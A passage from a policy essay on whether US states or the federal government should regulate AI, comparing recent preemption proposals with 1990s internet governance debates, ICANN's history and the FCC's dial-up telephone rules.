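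CCIA's forecasts for AI are larger still. In June 2025 it estimated that generative AI would improve the federal budget by a total of up to $269 billion over ten years if regulation was consistent. By December it estimated that a ten-year pause on state AI rules would save the federal government $600 billion, according to S&P Global (2025). No such pause has been tried, so neither figure can be checked yet.

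### The ten-year moratorium of 2025

Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, proposed a "learning period" for AI in 2024. His version was fairly modest. It would have stopped states from creating new agencies to regulate AI in general, but states could still have required companies to be open about how they used AI. He was especially worried about a California bill on the largest models, which the governor later vetoed.

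The House of Representatives went much further on 22 May 2025, when it passed a budget bill by 215 votes to 214. The bill would have stopped states for ten years from enforcing almost any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI. The ban also covered automated decision systems, such as software that scores job applicants. It exempted criminal laws and laws that applied to AI and other technology alike.

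The first difficulty was the Senate's budget rules, under which a bill that needs only a simple majority must deal with spending or revenue. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, therefore tied the ban to federal broadband grants. The Center for American Progress (2025), a left-leaning think tank, recounts that the Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on the rules, objected to his early wording. Cruz then connected enforcement more closely to the grants. The think tank argued that the new wording still amounted to a blanket ban and probably put at risk a state's share of the whole $42.5 billion programme as well as the $500 million the bill added.

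In the final days before the vote, Cruz and Senator Marsha Blackburn agreed on a five-year version of the ban with exceptions for laws on child safety and on artists' likenesses. Blackburn soon withdrew her support, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. That margin overstates the opposition, because once the deal had collapsed, supporters had little reason to defend the ban, and even Cruz voted to remove it.

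### How far the 1998 Act is a precedent

Ellen Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers, compared the two bans in *House Moratorium on State AI Laws is Over-Broad, Unproductive, and Likely Unconstitutional* (2025), while the Senate was still considering the House bill. She argued that they differ in federal power, scope and length.

Goodman accepted that Congress could reasonably treat internet transactions as interstate commerce, which the Constitution lets it regulate. She doubted that this covers all uses of AI, and gave the example of Tennessee regulating a product that a Tennessee company makes for Tennessee schools. Supporters can reply that the House text covered only systems that had entered interstate commerce, and that the Supreme Court has long let Congress regulate local activity that affects a national market. That seems a good answer for commercial models, but it is much less convincing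 for another of her examples, a Texas bill requiring state agencies to tell people when they are dealing with AI.

The objection about scope is stronger. The 1998 Act barred a few well-defined taxes, whereas the House bill barred almost every kind of regulation across a vaguely defined field. Goodman suggested that the bill could cover a city's rules for using data to decide which buildings to inspect first. She understates the contrast by describing the Act as a ban on taxing internet transactions in general, when it was narrower.

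The Act's original three years is a plausible period for learning, but Goodman called the House bill's ten years "virtually forever in AI time", and the speed of recent progress supports her. The House bill also had no equivalent of the 1998 commission, so nobody in particular would have been responsible for learning anything. However, Congress kept renewing the Act, so its short term is less reassuring than it looks.

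The bans also differ in what they prevent. A state that could not tax internet access could raise the revenue in other ways, but one that cannot enforce a rule against a dangerous or deceptive product may have no substitute unless a federal rule or its ordinary consumer law covers the same conduct.

Goodman also raised a constitutional doubt based on *Murphy v. NCAA*. In that 2018 case, the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that stopped states from legalising sports betting, holding that Congress may regulate people and companies but may not order state legislatures to pass laws or refrain from passing them. Goodman reported that some scholars think this reasoning would invalidate even a narrow tax ban like the 1998 Act.

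In the same decision, the Court said that Congress can still override state law if the federal law is best read as giving private parties a right or a duty. Its example was airline deregulation, where Congress barred states from regulating fares and so in effect gave airlines a right to set their own. Congress could similarly give AI developers a right to operate without state rules aimed at AI. Whether that would succeed would depend on the law's wording, and it is hard to see what private right would justify stopping a state from controlling how its own agencies use AI.

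### The case for one national rule

Supporters of preemption rely mainly on the burden of conflicting rules. CCIA argues that a company that must satisfy California, Texas, New York and Florida at once spends money on lawyers that it could have spent on the product, and may withhold a feature nationwide because one state forbids it. A developer usually trains one model for the whole country, so the strictest large state can set the rules for people who have no vote there. This seems a better argument than the analogy with taxes, because a provider can charge different taxes in different states much more easily than it can train 50 models.

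Reason's *Leaving AI Regulation to the States Could Strangle AI* (2025) cites a count of about 100 AI measures passed in 38 states. Crenshaw, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, reports more than 1,100 bills introduced in 2025, but that number is a poor measure of the burden on companies because most bills never pass.

It matters more whether the laws conflict, and the frontier safety laws mostly have not so far. New York and Illinois now have laws much like California's SB 53, and all three states require reports of serious incidents. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026) calls their transparency rules substantially identical. Illinois also requires independent audits. A company that can meet the strictest of the three laws can probably meet them all with little extra work. Rules on hiring, insurance and chatbots vary much more, so the complaint about a patchwork is stronger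 there.

Crenshaw also cites a forecast that Colorado's 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination would leave the state with 40,000 fewer jobs and $7 billion less in output. Colorado has since replaced the law with a milder one, so the forecast cannot be tested. The episode shows that a state can correct a rule it comes to think too expensive, as several states did when they repealed their taxes on internet access.

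In January 2026 a coalition including Thierer's R Street Institute made a narrower request. Its *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations* (2026) asked Congress to override certain AI-specific laws for a limited time while it developed a lasting national framework. A time limit puts some pressure on Congress to write the framework. But if companies prefer no rules to federal ones, they have a reason to delay it and ask for an extension.

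### The executive order and the White House framework

Supporters tried again in late 2025 to pass a moratorium, this time in the annual defence bill, and failed. On 11 December, President Trump then signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify the laws it considered most burdensome. He also threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with such laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration still needed either a court victory or an act of Congress.

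In its March 2026 legislative framework, the White House asked Congress to stop states from regulating the development of AI and to shield developers from some liability, but to let states keep their general powers to protect children and consumers and to control their own use of AI. Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* reports that Blackburn's draft of the same week would override at least some state AI laws while preserving some state consumer protection. By then, Republicans were arguing mainly about what the federal government should put in place of the state laws.

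### Preemption in exchange for federal duties

A bipartisan draft bill in June 2026 was the first detailed proposal to trade federal AI rules for limits on state laws. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published the 269-page Great American AI Act for comment, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. The bill would require large developers to publish safety frameworks, report critical incidents and submit to regular audits by licensed independent bodies. In return, it would bar states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models.

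Bullock, a researcher who works mainly on catastrophic AI risks, thought the federal duties were the best anyone had proposed. A federal agency could set minimum standards for safety documents and stop companies from hiring lenient auditors, which Illinois would struggle to do. He also argued that a law was urgent because officials would otherwise keep improvising, as the Commerce Department had on 12 June. It used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public.

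He nevertheless opposed the draft as written, because the ban on state laws was much broader than the federal duties. The draft defined development to include training and fine-tuning a model and deciding whether it was safe to release. Courts would probably judge a state law by what it did in practice, whatever it claimed to regulate. In 2012, the Supreme Court rejected a California ban on selling meat from pigs that could not walk, because the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which federal law governed. By the same reasoning, courts might strike down a state chatbot rule if a company could obey it only by retraining the model. Bullock expected the draft to override parts of a Texas law against developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material. Sacha Haworth, who runs the Tech Oversight Project, told the Washington Examiner that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal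 ceiling" (Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*).

Bullock worried most about a ban's effect on laws that states had not yet written. If AI becomes more dangerous by 2029, states would be unable to respond, and Congress might leave the 2026 rules in place indefinitely. This fear is reasonable, since the Internet Tax Freedom Act's three-year limit did not lead Congress to reconsider that policy.

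In July the sponsors responded to much of the criticism with a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), it would bar states from imposing new duties on developers only in the areas covered by the federal duties, which are transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risks from frontier models. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, subject to court review. No other federal official could restrict a model on those grounds, which would prevent a repeat of the June episode.

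| | Internet Tax Freedom Act (1998) | House moratorium (2025) | June draft (2026) | FRONTIER Act (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What states could not do | Tax internet access; impose multiple or discriminatory taxes on online commerce | Enforce most laws regulating AI | Enforce laws specifically regulating AI development | Add duties on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk |
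| Length | Three years, later permanent | Ten years | Three years | The sponsors' summary gives no end date |
| What Congress offered instead | A commission to study taxes | No federal safety rules | Safety duties on frontier developers | Safety duties on frontier developers, plus emergency orders |

The narrower wording won over some critics, including Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had objected mainly to the ban's breadth and now backs the bill, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Supporters of a national standard would still benefit. In a statement published by Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, Scott Peters, a California Democrat, praised the bill for replacing a patchwork of state rules with uniform ones. But the bill would not help a company worried about state laws on hiring or children's chatbots, because it leaves those laws in place.

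### After the November 2026 elections

Congress passed none of these proposals before the elections on 3 November. Franzen (2026) reported the next day, in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*, that Democrats had won both houses. They take control in January. On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act and promised to release the full text later, according to Targeted News Service.

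A broad moratorium like the one of 2025 now has very little chance of passing. Strong federal rules also face an obstacle, because President Trump can veto them and an override needs two-thirds of both houses of Congress. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) expects the veto threat to favour light-touch legislation on a few core concerns. The FRONTIER Act, which already has sponsors from both parties, might fit that description.

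Some Democrats, however, want more than the June draft offers. The House Democrats' AI commission said it "does not meet the enormity of the moment", and the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee has published her own plan for catastrophic risks (Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). Democrats can also wait, since without a federal law the states remain free to pass their own. Companies that want a single national standard have more reason to compromise, and they may have to accept stricter federal duties than they could have had in 2025.

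## Whether states, users or a private body would govern the network

The preemption fight is about whether the federal government or the states should regulate AI. In the 1990s, some writers went further and argued that no government could regulate the internet effectively or had any right to. Others expected ordinary law to be enough, or feared that governments and companies would gain too much control. Meanwhile, the Clinton administration handed management of the domain name system to a new private corporation. Doubts about whether governments can regulate effectively and proposals for private oversight have both returned with AI. Opponents of strict rules say such rules would drive development abroad, and some policymakers want government-licensed private bodies to check AI safety.

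### The case against territorial law

John Perry Barlow, a co-founder of EFF, wrote *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace* (1996) in response to President Clinton signing the Communications Decency Act. He told governments that they had no moral right to rule people online and no "methods of enforcement we have true reason to fear". He accused seven countries, including China, France and the United States, of putting up "guard posts" against free speech, and predicted that these might work "for a small time" but would fail once digital media were everywhere.

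Barlow accepted that governments would go on ruling "our bodies". That was a large concession, because it left every internet user physically subject to a government, and most users also have a home and a bank account that a government can reach.

Two lawyers, David Johnson and David Post, made a more careful argument in *Law And Borders* (1996). Law normally follows territory because a government controls its territory, acts mostly affect people nearby, and a border warns travellers that the rules are changing. They argued that none of this held online. A website in Brazil affects Brazilians no more than one in Belgium does, and users often do not know where either is. Minnesota's attorney general had claimed power over a foreign gambling site because Minnesotans could open it. Johnson and Post wrote that, by the same logic, Singapore or Iraq could regulate American companies, and every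 site would have to obey every country's laws.

They also expected attempts to control information at the border to "prove futile", at least in countries that wanted to take part in global commerce. There was too much traffic to inspect, and a determined user could appear to be somewhere else. They proposed that courts treat cyberspace as a separate place and defer to the rules its users and system operators made, much as governments let churches and stock exchanges run many of their own affairs.

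Under their proposal, governments should defer only if the online rules did not seriously harm "the vital interests of others who never visit this new space". Many of the hardest cases involve that kind of harm. Kenneth Zeran got death threats by telephone because of messages on AOL that he had not written, and it is not obvious why a rule agreed among AOL's users should have bound him.

### Goldsmith's reply

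Jack Goldsmith, then a law professor at the University of Chicago, thought the sceptics had misunderstood how law already worked offline. In *Against Cyberanarchy* (1998), he pointed out that countries often apply their laws to foreign conduct that causes harm at home. In 1993, for example, the US Supreme Court applied American antitrust law to London reinsurers whose conduct was legal in England.

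He also thought that the sceptics exaggerated the danger that people online would have to obey every country's laws at once. A country can pass a law that applies to the whole world, but it can usually enforce it only against people who are in the country, own assets there or can be extradited to it, so most people who post online face no real risk of punishment by most governments.

This raises the opposite problem, that a publisher can escape a law by moving abroad. Goldsmith answered that a government can still act on people and equipment at home. It can punish local users, make internet providers block material, regulate hardware and software, or stop banks from processing payments. Some people will get around these measures, but he argued that a rule can still work if it makes the forbidden activity burdensome enough. He claimed that such regulation was feasible and legitimate, but took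 no position on whether it was wise.

Post (2002), in *Against "Against Cyberanarchy"*, replied that rules for occasional cross-border disputes may not suit a world in which almost everything crosses a border. The objection is fair for a small publisher with readers everywhere, but much less so for a large company that can afford lawyers in every market.

Online gambling is a good test of Goldsmith's argument about intermediaries. In 2006 Congress barred financial companies from processing payments for illegal internet bets. PartyGaming, a poker company in Gibraltar, stopped taking American customers, who had supplied about three-quarters of its revenue, and its shares lost more than half their value in a day. Other offshore sites kept serving Americans, but the law had driven one of the biggest out of the American market without American officials having to act in Gibraltar.

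### The law of the horse and the law of code

Frank Easterbrook, a federal appeals judge, doubted that the internet needed its own body of law. His talk *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse* (1996) compared the subject to a course on horses. Courts decide many cases about people selling horses, racing them and being kicked by them, but he argued that a student learns more from the general law of contracts and torts. He thought lawyers' predictions about technology were likely to be wrong and called his own "worthless". He advised defining property rights clearly, letting people bargain and otherwise doing very little. Lawrence Lessig, a law professor who heard the talk, wrote in *The Law of the Horse* that Easterbrook was in effect telling a room full of internet lawyers to "go home".

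Easterbrook was right that general law could handle many online matters, including most contracts and fraud. But Congress wrote special rules for two of the largest questions of the period, whether online services were liable for their users' posts and for their users' copyright infringement, and the internet industry came to depend on those rules.

Lessig thought Barlow and Easterbrook had both overlooked the most important regulator, software. In *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace*, Lessig (1999) rejected the idea that cyberspace was free by nature. The internet's basic protocols moved data without identifying the sender or examining the content, which made control difficult, but engineers had chosen that design and could add to it. A magazine essay, *Lawrence Lessig on the increasing regulation of cyberspace* (Lessig, 2000), described two additions that companies were already developing.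 One would certify facts about users, such as age or nationality, and the other would label content. Together they would let a website or a government decide who could see what.

Lessig expected business to build most of this because it wanted secure payments and protection against copying. In the book's preface, he forecast control "exercised by technologies of commerce, backed by the rule of law". He concluded that even if the internet were left alone, programmers would regulate it by deciding how much privacy and anonymity people had, so the public should have a say. In *What Larry Doesn't Get*, a review of the book, Post (2000) objected that collective decisions were not the only alternative, since people could choose among competing designs. Such choice works best where switching is easy, but people can seldom easily leave a service that all their friends use.

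### Yahoo in a French court

The first major test began in April 2000, when a French anti-racism group and a French Jewish student group sued Yahoo in Paris. People in France could see hundreds of Nazi objects for auction on Yahoo's American site, and French law made displaying such objects a crime. On 22 May Judge Jean-Jacques Gomez ordered Yahoo to make it impossible to reach the auctions from France. Yahoo replied that no technology could do this and that the First Amendment would prevent enforcement in the United States.

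The judge asked three experts, including Vinton Cerf, one of the internet's original designers, whether Yahoo could tell which visitors were French. The County Court of Paris' *Interim Court Order* (2000) sets out their calculation. The French trade association for internet providers said that about 79 per cent of its members' connections used addresses identifiable as French. Its members served about 87 per cent of home users. The experts multiplied the two figures, which gives 69 per cent, and settled on 70. Many of the rest used America Online, whose French customers appeared to be in Virginia.

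Two of the experts thought asking the remaining visitors to declare their nationality would raise the total to nearly 90 per cent. Yahoo was also already showing French visitors advertisements in French, which undercut its claim that it could not recognise them. This is close to what Lessig had forecast, since Yahoo had built the tool for business reasons and a government then found a use for it.

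In November the judge gave Yahoo three months to comply, after which it would face a penalty of 100,000 francs (about €15,000) a day. Cerf worried about unwarranted regulation of the internet, according to The New York Times. Early in 2001 Yahoo banned items that glorified hate groups from its auctions everywhere, but said the French orders were not the reason. An American judge ruled that the First Amendment barred enforcement of the orders. The Ninth Circuit appeals court threw out Yahoo's suit in *Yahoo! Inc. v. La Ligue Contre Le Racisme et L'Antisemitisme* (2006). By then the French court had still not imposed any penalty.

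The case mostly supports Goldsmith. Yahoo had a French subsidiary and French advertisers, so it had reason to care about an order that no American court would enforce. But Johnson and Post had identified a real problem. If the French case did influence Yahoo's decision, a judge in Paris changed what Americans could buy from one another. Something similar had happened in December 1995, when Bavarian officials threatened to prosecute CompuServe over pornography. According to Goldsmith, the company blocked the offending discussion groups for its customers worldwide because it could not block them in Germany alone.

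Better location technology has reduced that problem. The Paris experts warned that their 70 per cent success rate might fall because more users were hiding their addresses. It rose instead, and commercial services now claim to identify the right country more than 99 per cent of the time, although users can still evade them with a VPN.

### China and the Jell-O remark

In March 2000 President Clinton was trying to persuade Congress to normalise trade with China before China joined the World Trade Organization. In *Remarks at the Paul H. Nitze School of Advanced International Studies* (Clinton, 2000), he said that China had been trying to crack down on the internet, and drew laughter when he added, "Good luck! That's sort of like trying to nail Jell-O to the wall."

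In the speech, Clinton predicted that the number of Chinese internet addresses would rise from 9 million to more than 20 million that year, and China's official count of users did pass 22 million. He said that trade would not guarantee political reform, but also that economic innovation and political empowerment would "inevitably go hand in hand". That forecast failed. China now has more than a billion internet users and some of the world's leading technology companies, and it is still a one-party state.

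All internet traffic between China and other countries passes through a small number of state-controlled gateways, where equipment blocks forbidden addresses and cuts off suspicious connections. Inside the country, companies must delete banned material to keep their licences, and users must register under their real names. Freedom House, an American group that monitors political rights, reported in 2025 that the national system blocked thousands of domains and that Henan Province had added its own blocking system.

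People can get around the blocks, as Johnson and Post expected, but most do not try. In an experiment with about 1,800 university students in Beijing, published in 2019, the economists Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave some of the students free software for reaching blocked sites. Nearly half never activated it, and those who did spent almost no time on foreign news. When the researchers also paid students to read foreign news for a few months, many kept reading it afterwards. A censor can therefore succeed by making information inconvenient to reach, as long as most people do not know what the blocked sites offer.

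Barlow's forecast about guard posts proved wrong in China, and so did Easterbrook's main prediction, that China "must follow the international consensus" if it wanted to connect. China adopted the common technical standards, as Easterbrook expected, but still decided what its citizens could read.

Johnson and Post thought a government determined to block information would have to give up the internet or try to control all of it. Other governments are now finding options between these two. *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (Vesteinsson, 2026), Freedom House's latest annual survey, reports that Iran cut most of its people off for about 88 days after the American and Israeli attack in February. By May, providers were selling a connection to the outside world at five times the usual price to people who agreed to surveillance. Russia has drawn up a list of approved services that stay available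 during shutdowns. These methods are also spreading. According to TechRadar's *Global internet freedoms deteriorated (again) in 2025*, China is helping Pakistan build a similar filtering system.

Democracies have found it harder to change what users do. By March 2026, platforms had removed about 5 million accounts under Australia's ban on social media for under-16s, but Vesteinsson cites an early survey in which 85 per cent of children under 16 said they still used social media. Goldsmith was right that an imperfect rule can still work, but whether a particular rule does has to be checked case by case.

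### European law outside Europe

The European Union has shown that a government with a large market can regulate companies abroad. Its General Data Protection Regulation, in force since 2018, covers foreign companies that sell to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there, with fines of up to 4 per cent of worldwide turnover. In 2023 Ireland's regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion under it for sending Europeans' data to the United States. The Los Angeles Times and the Chicago Tribune responded to the regulation by blocking European readers, which Johnson and Post had assumed a website could not do.

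European judges have also used location technology to limit the effect of their own rulings. In 2019 the EU's highest court held that EU law required Google to remove certain links about people from search results in Europe, but not worldwide. But a week later the same court allowed national judges to order Facebook to remove defamatory posts everywhere. A company with assets in Europe may therefore still have to apply one country's law worldwide.

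Lessig's forecast that the internet would become easy to regulate has largely come true, though not in every market. His preface predicted, as an example, that record companies would build copy controls into music players with the law's support. The companies' joint standard collapsed in 2001, and Apple's store dropped copy protection for songs in 2009 because customers disliked it, though films and streaming services still used it.

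Lessig also saw that an identity check could tell a site only that a visitor was an adult, or could give it the visitor's name, address and everything else on a card. Vesteinsson reports that current age checks rely on mass data collection or sensitive information such as face scans and identity documents. In 2025 a breach at a contractor may have exposed 70,000 photographs of identity documents that Discord users had sent in to challenge estimates of their age. Lessig expected this kind of design if neither customers nor the law demanded privacy.

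### A private corporation for names

While scholars argued about whether anyone could govern the internet, the Clinton administration had to decide who would run the domain name system, the directory that turns a name such as example.com into the numerical address computers use. To find example.com, a computer first contacts a "root" server, which directs it to the registry, the organization that keeps the list of .com names. The registry then directs it to example.com. Whoever controls the root decides which endings, such as .com, exist and who runs them.

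In the mid-1990s Jon Postel, a computer scientist in California, managed the top of this directory under government contracts. A company called Network Solutions had a monopoly on registering .com names and charged $50 a year. Names went to whoever asked first, so speculators and pranksters took famous names. Easterbrook noted that clinton96.org led to a satire of the President's campaign.

The 1997 Framework favoured private leadership. In June 1998 a Commerce Department policy statement, known as the White Paper, called for a private non-profit corporation to take over. The department's aims were stability, competition, private "bottom-up" coordination and representation of users around the world. It hoped to withdraw before 2000, or by 30 September 2000 at the latest. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) opened that autumn, with the technology writer Esther Dyson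 as its first chair. Lessig wrote that some people thought it would become "the government of the Internet".

### Why American oversight lasted until 2016

The U.S. government gave up its role 16 years later than forecast. At first the Commerce Department extended its agreements because ICANN had not finished the tasks the department had set. Later the government decided that it did not want to leave. In 2005 it announced that it would keep its power to approve changes to the root, while other governments were pressing for a United Nations body to take over.

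Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance in 2013 made this position harder to defend abroad. In March 2014 the department said it would give up its role, as long as no government or group of governments replaced it. ICANN's members spent two years negotiating new rules for holding its board to account, and Congress delayed the change by restricting the department's spending on it. The last contract expired on 1 October 2016, after a federal judge refused four states' request to block the change.

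Senator Ted Cruz warned that the handover would help China, Russia and Iran censor the internet. So far that forecast has failed. Those countries censor it through their own networks. When Ukraine asked ICANN in 2022 to remove Russia's .ru ending, ICANN refused, saying its job was to keep the system working, not to punish anyone.

### Prices, trademarks and accountability

ICANN has done its technical job well. The domain name system has grown from a few million names to more than 360 million without a serious failure of the root.

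ICANN's record on prices is mixed. From 1999 it let many companies, called registrars, sell .com names, and the usual retail price soon fell from $50 to between $10 and $15. But one company, now Verisign, still runs the .com registry and charges registrars a wholesale fee for every name. That fee rose from $6 in 2000 to $10.26 in 2024, so it has barely changed after inflation, although computing has become far cheaper. About two-thirds of Verisign's revenue in 2024 was operating profit. ICANN's contract makes it very hard to offer the .com registry to another bidder. In 2012 ICANN agreed to let Verisign keep raising prices, but the Commerce Department froze them for six years.

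ICANN also gave trademark owners a cheap alternative to court. Under a policy adopted in 1999, an owner can take over a domain name by proving that it is confusingly similar to the trademark, that the holder has no legitimate interest in it, and that the holder registered and used it in bad faith. Cases usually take about two months, and the loser pays no damages. The policy works well against obvious squatters, but it lets the trademark owner choose which organisation hears the case. The law professor Michael Geist found in 2001 that owners won more than 80 per cent of cases at the two most popular organisations and 63 per cent at a smaller rival, which closed that year. The gap does not prove bias, because the owners' cases may not have been equally strong at all three, but it does show why a judge should not depend on one side for business.

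Accountability has been ICANN's weakest point. In 2000 it let internet users around the world elect five directors, but it abolished these elections two years later. Karl Auerbach, elected by North Americans, had to sue ICANN to see its records. In 2019 ICANN removed the price limits on .org names, which charities often use, although nearly all of the more than 3,000 public comments opposed the change. A few months later the non-profit group that controlled the .org registry agreed to sell it to a private equity firm for $1.1 billion. ICANN blocked the sale in 2020, two weeks after California's attorney general urged it to. The 2016 rules had already given ICANN's members the power to remove directors and reject budgets, but pressure from a government official still seems to have mattered.

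### Would AI development move abroad?

Opponents of California's vetoed 2024 bill on the largest AI models revived the argument that strict rules are self-defeating. OpenAI warned that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, replied that it covered any company doing business in California, wherever it was headquartered. Goldsmith had made the same argument about websites, and it is stronger for AI because a frontier developer has highly paid staff, enormous data centres and large corporate customers that some government can reach. It would also need advanced chips, which the United States controls through export licences.

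Italy has twice tried to enforce its privacy rules against foreign AI companies. In March 2023 its privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, then restored it about four weeks later after adding privacy notices and a question about users' ages. In January 2025 the regulator acted against DeepSeek, a Chinese company, and its app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores. But DeepSeek had published the weights of its leading model, and Italians could still download and run them without the company's help.

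Open weights are therefore the best evidence for the futility argument. Governments can pressure the sites that host weights and the cloud companies that run them, and this may be enough to shape what most people use. That is all China's censors need, but, as with encryption software, it would not stop a small, skilled group. Rules on closed models can still delay the spread of new capabilities, but perhaps not for long, since Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best closed ones.

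Relocation could also be a problem before a model is released. A country can refuse to let a foreign company sell a dangerous model to its citizens, but it has little power over a model that the company trains abroad and uses only internally. If the main danger comes before release, governments would need to agree on common rules.

Lessig's point about code applies here too. A company's decisions about what its model will refuse to say affect far more people than most laws do, and governments influence those decisions. Chinese rules require public chatbots to respect "core socialist values", and DeepSeek's model avoided questions about the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings even for users abroad. The American company Perplexity retrained the model to answer them, which was possible because its weights were open. Lessig favoured open-source software partly because it made government control harder,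 and he expected critics to object that it would also stop governments from doing good. A similar objection applies to open AI models, because anyone who can remove a model's censorship can also remove its safety training.

### Private verifiers for AI

Some proposals would give part of the government's job of regulating AI to private organisations. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor, and Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, set out one version in 2019. The government would set the goals and license competing private regulators, and every AI company would have to hire one. Hadfield and Clark hoped competition would produce better ways of testing AI than a government agency could devise.

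California's SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, had a similar design but was voluntary. In an early version, the state's attorney general would approve private bodies to set safety standards and certify developers who met them. A certified developer would gain a defence against lawsuits over personal injury or property damage. The attorney general could withdraw approval from a body that lost its independence or failed to enforce its standards. The federal bills of 2026 also rely on licensed auditors, but they make audits compulsory and do not offer this defence.

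ICANN's technical success is encouraging because it shows that a private body can do a difficult job for decades. But the job was unusually easy to check, because millions of people notice within hours if the root fails. A verifier that approves an unsafe AI model may look competent for years, because catastrophes are rare. This weakens Hadfield and Clark's plan to judge private regulators by their results. ICANN also controlled the root, so registries could not ignore it. An AI verifier would have only the power the law gave it, and a developer could leave a voluntary scheme.

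The trademark cases point to the most serious risk, which is that verifiers would have a reason to be lenient if developers chose and paid them. TRUSTe had the same incentive when it sold privacy seals to the websites it policed. SB 813 would have strengthened that incentive, because a developer could also use its certificate to defeat an injured person's lawsuit. A public official could instead assign verifiers to developers and pay the verifiers from a common fee. The law could also deny the defence to a developer that had hidden evidence from its verifier or ignored a known danger.

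ICANN's history also suggests that the government should keep some authority after handing work to a private body. The Commerce Department froze .com prices after ICANN had agreed to let them rise, and California's attorney general intervened over .org. An official who oversees AI verifiers would need similar powers, along with enough technical staff to repeat some of their tests. That would cost more than only licensing private bodies, but without it the official would have to rely on the verifiers' own claims of competence.

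## The telephone regulation that the early internet relied on

While scholars debated whether governments could regulate websites, most Americans reached those websites over a heavily regulated network. Until the late 1990s, nearly every home user went online over the local telephone company's wires. The company was usually a monopoly and operated under common carriage, the duty of a network owner to serve all customers on equal terms. State and federal regulators controlled its prices, and it could not refuse a call just because the number belonged to an online service.

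### How the rules opened the telephone network

Until 1968 AT&T, which ran most of the US telephone system, barred customers from attaching any device it had not supplied. When Thomas Carter sold a device that linked a telephone to a two-way radio, AT&T threatened his customers with penalties. The FCC ruled that people could attach any equipment that did not harm the network, and in 1975 it set technical standards that any manufacturer could meet. People could therefore buy a modem in a shop and plug it in. *The FCC and the Unregulation of the Internet* (Oxman, 1999), a paper by an FCC lawyer, argues that without this rule the internet probably could not have developed.

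In 1966, three years before ARPANET linked its first computers, the FCC opened the first of three proceedings known as the Computer Inquiries. The FCC asked whether it should regulate computer services sold over telephone lines. In 1971 it decided not to, because many firms already offered such services and nothing stopped others from joining them. It worried more that telephone companies selling their own data services could give rivals worse lines, or use profits from their telephone monopolies to undercut them. It therefore required telephone companies to put their data businesses in separate affiliates and to give competitors the same treatment as those affiliates.

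The second inquiry, which ended in 1980, separated "basic" services, which only carry information, from "enhanced" services, which process or store it. Common carriage rules continued to apply only to basic services. Oxman compares the telephone line to an oil pipeline and the internet provider to a refinery on that pipeline. The third inquiry let telephone companies bring their data businesses back in-house, but they still had to sell the underlying lines to competitors at published prices.

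The FCC also had to decide what online services should pay local telephone companies. Long-distance companies paid them a per-minute charge at each end of a call, which regulators set above cost to keep local service cheap, especially in rural areas. Online services also used local lines to connect people with distant computers, but in 1983 the FCC exempted them from these access charges and treated them as ordinary business customers. It proposed ending the exemption in 1987 but dropped the idea in 1988 after users protested against a "modem tax".

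Together, these rules made a dial-up connection work as follows:

1. A customer plugged in a modem from any manufacturer and dialled a local number.
2. The local call usually cost nothing extra, however long it lasted, because most households paid a flat monthly price for local service.
3. The telephone company had to connect the call, and had to sell the internet provider business lines at the regulated price.
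4. The provider paid a flat monthly price for each line and nothing for incoming calls.
5. The provider needed no federal licence and could charge whatever it liked.

A small firm could offer dial-up internet service with a bank of modems and a leased line to the internet. By 1999, according to Oxman, more than 6,000 providers did so, some with only a few hundred customers, and over 95 per cent of Americans could choose among at least four local providers.

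### A monthly bill with and without per-minute charges

According to Oxman, a home telephone line cost about $20 a month and unlimited dial-up access slightly less. Suppose a household spent an hour a day online, about average for America Online's members by then. Without the exemption, its internet provider would have owed the local telephone company an access charge for every minute and passed it on to the household. The example below uses 2 cents a minute, roughly what long-distance companies paid at each end of a call in the late 1990s.

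| Time online each month | Bill with the exemption | Access charges at 2 cents a minute | Bill without the exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | $40 | $12 | $52 |
| 30 hours | $40 | $36 | $76 |
| 60 hours | $40 | $72 | $112 |

People would have spent less time online to save money. British users were already doing this, Oxman suggests, because they paid by the minute for local calls. In 2000, Britain's regulator made BT, the former state monopoly, sell flat-rate connections to rival providers.

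Under the exemption, long-distance callers kept paying charges that helped support the local network, while online services used the same network without paying those charges. Telephone companies also complained that hour-long modem calls tied up equipment built for short conversations. The FCC was in effect favouring a new industry over an old one rather than leaving the market alone.

### Did the FCC regulate the internet?

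Oxman calls the FCC's policy "unregulation" and concludes that the agency should not automatically extend old rules to new technologies. Ajit Pai, who became FCC chairman in 2017, also treated the period as a model of restraint. Benton's *What the World Wide Web of the 1990s can teach us* reports that he praised a bipartisan decision not to subject internet providers to rules written for a 1930s telephone monopoly.

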